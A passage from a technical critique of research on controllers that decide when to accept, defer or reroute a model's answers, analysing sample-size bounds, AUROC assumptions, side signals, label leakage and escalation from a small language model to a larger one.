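- δ is the accepted chance that the measured gain has the wrong sign, so that a harmful controller looks useful or a useful one looks harmful.

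The logarithm is natural. The break-even rate comes from three average losses: L_r for using a right answer, L_w for using a wrong one and L_a for the fallback.

α_min = (L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r)

Under Chow's rule these losses are 0, 1 and c, so α_min is simply c.

For α = 0.75, β = 0.2, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.375 × 3.69 / (0.3 × 0.04), or about 116 cases. The controller would reject about 35 of them. If 75% of the rejected answers are wrong, the standard error of that percentage is about 7 points. The margin of 20 points is about 2.7 standard errors, which is what the formula requires at δ = 0.05. Halving the margin to 10 points quadruples the number of cases needed to about 461.

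The derivation uses Bernstein's inequality to bound estimation errors but leaves out a smaller term. With that term, the guarantee requires about 189 cases instead of 116. But the bound is conservative. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the sign was right 95% of the time with 43% to 69% of the cases required by the shorter formula.

The formula gives the number of cases needed to judge an existing score. It excludes the cases needed to train the score, so it can explain only part of what goes wrong on a small dataset. For FOLIO it gives 1,898 cases, more than nine times the 203 available. The dataset is therefore too small to guarantee the sign of a per-case controller's gain, but this doesn't imply that the true gain is negative.

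### AUROC in place of precision

The proof also needs an assumption that is hard to defend. Rejection has a net benefit only when precision, the share of rejected answers that are wrong, exceeds a break-even rate. The formula uses the AUROC instead of precision, and the theorem assumes that precision exceeds the break-even rate by at least as much as the AUROC does.

Precision depends on how common errors are, but the AUROC does not, because it compares right answers with wrong ones. If a classifier misreads 5% of films, c = 0.15, and the score is random, the AUROC is 0.5, which is 0.35 above the break-even rate. The formula then gives a threshold of about 51 cases. But only 5% of the rejected answers would be wrong, so rejecting any share of the films raises the loss. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption fails here, but someone who computed only the AUROC would not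 notice that failure.

The assumption also fails on one of the four datasets, A-OKVQA. The model answers 83.06% of the 1,145 questions correctly, leaving 194 errors. Rejecting 30% of the questions means rejecting about 343, so even a perfect score, which would put all 194 errors in that group, would have a precision of only 56.5%. The published values imply a break-even rate of 0.874 − 0.246 = 62.8%. No score can therefore make rejecting 30% of the questions worthwhile, yet under the formula per-case control counts as viable with just 45 cases.

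Jiang and colleagues use the same argument about rare errors to rule out a gain on SMS-Spam, but they do not apply it to A-OKVQA. A per-case controller can still gain on A-OKVQA by rejecting fewer questions or by passing some to the larger model. It beat the fixed action in the main comparison, as predicted, but the theorem does not support that prediction.

A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring precision directly, counting the errors among the cases that a trial version of its gate would reject. The four correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROCs and margins from the same test cases they used to compare the classes.

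### What the theory covers

None of the theorems gives a condition under which a prior-gated controller beats the other classes. The sample-size threshold and a lower bound that matches it up to a constant apply to per-case controllers. Another theorem shows that a partition router's gain over the best fixed action is a sum over groups, each weighted by its size.

Two general results apply to prior-gated controllers. The first is that no controller can gain more than the share of cases that some other action would improve, multiplied by the largest possible improvement. The second limits the loss from choosing a class by cross-validation. For 5,000 cases, four classes and losses between 0 and 1, that limit is about 0.2, far larger than any difference between the classes in the experiments below.

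The theoretical case for the prior-gated class therefore rests on the nesting, where its advantage comes only from a side signal that the other classes do not have. A per-case controller with that signal could copy any prior-gated rule, because "follow the signal if it is confident, otherwise use the fallback" is itself a function of X and Z. In the notation used for gates, no prior-gated rule can have a lower risk than L(X, Z). When a prior-gated controller beats a per-case controller, the reason may be the extra information or the form of the rule, and only an experiment that gives both controllers the same information can separate them.

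### Text in images

The main experiment on prior gating uses TextVQA, a set of questions about photographs that contain writing, such as signs and labels. Jiang and colleagues prepared two simple answering methods. The direct method predicts an answer from the question and the kinds of objects in the image. The copying method picks an answer from the text that optical character recognition (OCR) finds in the image. A controller chooses one method for each of 5,000 questions. The loss is one minus accuracy, with partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave.

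The side signal consists of properties of the OCR text, including the confidence of the copying method. The prior-gated controller copies the text when this confidence is high and otherwise uses a learned fallback to choose. The other controller classes take as input the direct method's confidence, the question's length and wording, and the kinds of object in the image.

| Class | Best rule | Uses the OCR signal | Loss |
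|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | Always copy | No | 0.8463 |
| Partition router | Decision tree | No | 0.8445 |
| Per-case controller | Logistic regression | No | 0.8595 |
| Prior-gated controller | OCR confidence, then fallback | Yes | 0.8212 |

The prior-gated controller improves on the partition router by 0.0233, or about 117 more correct answers in 5,000. Jiang and colleagues describe this gap as 10.8 standard deviations, but those standard deviations measure how much the results vary across random splits of the same questions into training and test sets, not how much the gap would vary with other questions.

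The published accuracies put a rough limit on that variation. Two controllers can score differently on a question only if the two answering methods score differently on it. The methods are right on 15.4% and 8.4% of questions, so their scores can differ on at most about 24% of questions, counting partial credit proportionally. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the gap is at most about 0.007. The gap is at least 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular questions in the dataset.

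The cause of the gap is less clear. Jiang and colleagues did not test a per-case controller with the same OCR signal on TextVQA. They attribute their per-case controller's poor result to the missing information, since 5,000 questions are plenty by their formula. Missing information could explain why the controller failed to beat the fixed action, but not why it did worse, because a per-case controller can choose to always copy without any information about the question. Something in the training must have led it away from that rule. One possible cause is the many questions on which both methods fail, because a controller trained to predict the better method learns nothing useful from a tie. Better training might therefore have narrowed the gap even without the OCR signal.

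The signal comes from the image. If X were the whole photograph, the OCR text would be a function of X, and V would be zero by the data-processing inequality. The signal is new only relative to the few features the other controllers had. In the hospital example, this is like adding a program that reads the printed labels on the film rather than a blood test.

Accuracy was very low. The prior-gated controller raised it from 15.4% to 17.9%, and a perfect choice between the two methods could not have exceeded 23.8%. A separate OCR signal would probably add less to a vision-language model that reads the writing itself, and that model's remaining mistakes could be of a different kind. The test shows that a gate can use a signal that the rest of the system does not, but the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

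### A signal independent of the input

Jiang and colleagues also built a synthetic test in which the side signal z is a random number, independent of the input. As long as z affects correctness, such a signal is certain to contain information that the input lacks. They generated cases in four overlapping groups, with the chance of a right answer given by

log-odds of a right answer = 1.6 s(X) + λz + b

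Here s(X) is a signal that a controller can compute from the input, b is a small adjustment for the group, and λ sets how strongly z affects correctness. The prior-gated controller accepts the model's answer if z is above 1 and defers if z is below −1, each of which happens in about 16% of cases. For the other 68%, where z is between −1 and 1, it uses a logistic regression on X trained only on cases in that range.

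The experiments tested every combination of six values of λ between 0 and 4 and five sample sizes between 300 and 4,800. The per-case controller, which does not receive z, did better in all ten settings with λ at 0 or 0.5, and the prior-gated controller did better in all twenty settings with λ at 1 or more. Sample size did not change which controller did better, as one would expect if the outcome depends on which controller has the information.

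The losses at 4,800 cases show where the gate's lead comes from.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-case controller, X only | 0.23 | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| Prior-gated controller | 0.264 | 0.23 to 0.24 | about −0.03 |
| Lead of the prior-gated controller | −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.07 | about +0.10 |

About 30% of the change in the gate's lead over the per-case controller comes from the gate improving. The rest comes from the per-case controller getting worse, which the design ensures. When λ rises and the coefficient of s(X) stays at 1.6, more of the outcome depends on z, so the input predicts it less well. Jiang and colleagues describe the per-case controller's rising loss as a control rather than a finding.

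At any single value of λ, both controllers face the same cases, and the difference between them is real. At λ = 4, a hospital using the gate would have a loss 0.06 to 0.07 lower than one using only X. But the gate's loss at λ = 4 is no lower than the per-case controller's loss at λ = 0. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a controller does badly when it lacks a variable that correctness depends on.

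The gate also leaves much of the signal unused. At λ = 4, a case with average input and z = 0.75 has log-odds of 3, so the model is right about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% at z = −0.75. Because both values lie between −1 and 1, the gate sends both cases to a fallback that treats them the same. When z is outside that range, the gate ignores X. Jiang and colleagues did not include a logistic regression on X and z together, which would have almost exactly the form that generated the data and should beat the gate with thousands of cases.

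When λ is zero, the gate does harm because it accepts 16% of cases and defers another 16% at random, overriding a controller that had useful information about them. For the three groups of films with error rates of 5%, 20% and 45%, at c = 0.15, the best input-only gate has a loss of 0.117, compared with 0.233 for accepting every film and 0.15 for deferring every film. A gate of this kind with a worthless signal would have a loss of 0.16 × 0.233 + 0.16 × 0.15 + 0.68 × 0.117 = 0.14.

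This result is consistent with the nesting. The prior-gated class contains every per-case controller, including the winner, but the tested rule could not reproduce the winner because its cutoffs were fixed at 1 and −1. If the hospital had tuned the cutoffs on past cases, it could have found that the gate should hardly ever act on the signal.

The same harm occurs outside simulations. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied language-model agents that sort scientific papers into 40 subjects. One source of answers is a graph neural network, which uses a paper's features and citation links. Another is an agent that looks up the subjects of the linked papers. They tested a gate that uses the look-up when enough of the linked papers share a subject, and the network otherwise. For papers that shared a subject with at least 70% of their linked papers, the gate raised accuracy from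 0.71 to 0.83. For those that shared a subject with fewer than 30%, it lowered accuracy from 0.29 to 0.18. Overall accuracy fell from 0.481 to 0.475. The gate used the look-up whenever enough linked papers shared a subject, even when that subject was the wrong answer.

An evaluation with a single random seed had suggested an overall gain of 0.07, which disappeared with five seeds.

### Rationales that contain the answer

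Each A-OKVQA question comes with three short explanations written by people. Jiang and colleagues tested a gate that keeps the model's answer if any content word from it appears in any explanation, and otherwise uses a partition router. The model's answer matched an explanation on 70.4% of the questions, and 94.4% of those answers were right, compared with 56.0% of the rest.

No deployed system could use this signal. According to Jiang and colleagues, the explanations were written after the answers had been collected, by people who were asked to explain why the correct answer is correct. Such an explanation usually contains the correct answer or words close to it, so comparing it with the model's answer is close to grading that answer against an answer key. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the test an oracle experiment and exclude it from their main comparison.

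This is label leakage, in which a feature in the training data contains the outcome the system is supposed to predict. Side signals are especially prone to it because they often come from records that people complete later. For example, a tuberculosis clinic's files might include a note that a patient has started treatment. In old records, the note would be a very accurate sign of which "no" answers from the classifier were wrong. But the doctor wrote it after seeing the sputum culture, so the field is empty when the gate has to decide. A hospital can guard against this by storing the time of every entry and using only what existed when the decision was made. The OCR text passes this check because a program can extract it before anyone answers the question.

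Jiang and colleagues gave per-case controllers the explanations in three forms. The explanations are useless in practice, but the experiment includes the comparison that the TextVQA test lacks.

| Controller | Loss |
|---|---|
| Per-case, no explanations | 0.3805 |
| Per-case, with a feature for an exact match | 0.3749 |
| Per-case, with statistics on overlapping text | 0.3737 |
| Per-case, with 200 word features | 0.3847 |
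| Gate on a matching word, then partition router | 0.3554 |

The gate beats the per-case controller without explanations by 0.025. The best controller with explanations closes only 0.007 of that gap. The remaining 0.018 cannot come from access to the explanations, since both the gate and that controller have them. This suggests that a fixed rule can be easier to get right than a learned one when there are only 1,145 cases. The learner also did worse with the 200 word features than with none, which is consistent with this. The comparison isn't exact, because the controllers with explanations use boosted decision trees and the one without uses logistic regression, but it is still the best evidence in the study that the form of a prior-gated rule can help. How far this holds for a signal that does not contain the answer is an open question.

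### With and without the signal

The easiest way to isolate the value of a signal is to train the same learner twice on the same cases, once on X alone and once on X and Z, and compare the losses on new cases. If the learner comes close to the best gate both times, the difference in loss estimates V. A prior-gated rule can then be compared with the learner trained on X and Z. Both have the same information, so the difference between their losses shows the effect of the rule's form.

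Even a partial version of this test can expose misleading results. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) studied when to pass a question from a small language model to a larger one. Their signal measures how much ten sampled answers from the small model disagree in meaning, and they compared it with a simple measure of the question's difficulty. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the small model's errors.

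| Questions | Disagreement among answers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic, first run | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Synthetic arithmetic, second run | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| GSM8K, 250 questions | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| GSM8K, 150 other questions | 0.863 | 0.621 |

On the synthetic questions, difficulty is the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a program can compute from the text without running any model. The researchers first accepted the 0.830 as a success but withdrew the claim after this comparison. On GSM8K, they measured difficulty by counting the calculation steps in the reference solution. That count is not available when a system has to decide, so the baseline had an unfair advantage, but the disagreement signal still did much better.

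Comparing two AUROCs does not show what one signal adds to the other. Two signals with an AUROC of 0.83 could detect the same errors, or they could detect different errors and work very well together. The tie on synthetic arithmetic is a good reason to doubt the disagreement signal, but does not prove it redundant. Testing that would require training one router on difficulty alone and another on difficulty and disagreement. The GSM8K result is stronger, but it compares disagreement only with a count of steps, and a better estimate of difficulty from the question might predict more of the errors.

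The comparison should also include the cost of the signal. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate that an answer from their larger model costs 12 units, where one unit is the cost of an answer from the small model. Drawing ten samples from the small model per question and sending 56% of the questions to the larger model costs 16.7 units per question, more than always using the larger model. With five samples, the cost fell to 11.6 units, and the router answered 52.0% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for the larger model alone.

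Extra features can change a learner's results even if they are noise, so another control is to shuffle the signal among the cases. Wang and Vemuri used this control on four features, including the network's confidence and the agreement among linked papers. A nearest-neighbour rule based on these features reached an accuracy of 0.537, compared with 0.469 when they shuffled the features and 0.481 for the agent that nearly always repeated the network's answer. Choosing the best source for every paper with hindsight would have given 0.656. They conclude that the available information limits the gate more than the type of router does. Part of the gap to 0.656 may be impossible for any gate to close, because some of the answers chosen with hindsight were right by luck.

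A single comparison with and without the signal measures its value at only one degree of dependence between Z and X. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic test uses the most favourable case and overstates what a signal that overlaps with the input would add. Repeating the comparison with increasing overlap would show how quickly the advantage shrinks.

The clinic with equal numbers of clear and murky films illustrates what such a study might find. The classifier misreads 10% of the clear films and 40% of the murky ones, and c is 0.15. Suppose the gate receives one alarm per film but cannot tell its source. For some films the alarm comes from the strong blood test, which is independent of the film given correctness. For the rest it comes from the assistant's note, which only repeats whether the film looks murky. The prior-gated rule in the table defers whenever the alarm fires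 and otherwise uses the best gate for the film alone. The last column gives the number of test films needed for the gain from adding the signal to equal two standard errors.

| Share of alarms from the note | Film only | Film and signal | Prior-gated rule | Test films needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 220 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 460 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 450 |
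| 75% | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 1,800 |
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.128 | – |

The value of the signal falls from 0.034 to zero as the note replaces the blood test. The prior-gated rule misses some of that value when the signal is most useful, because it never treats the alarm's silence as a reason to accept a murky film. It does slightly worse than the best joint gate when a quarter of the alarms come from the note, and equally well when half or three quarters do. When the alarm only repeats the film, the rule does worse than having no signal, because it defers clear films that the hospital should accept. A test of a few hundred films under the conditions in the first row would be enough to show a benefit from adding the signal, whichever rule the hospital used. When three quarters of the alarms come from the note, the hospital would need about 1,800 films to detect a gain of 0.005.
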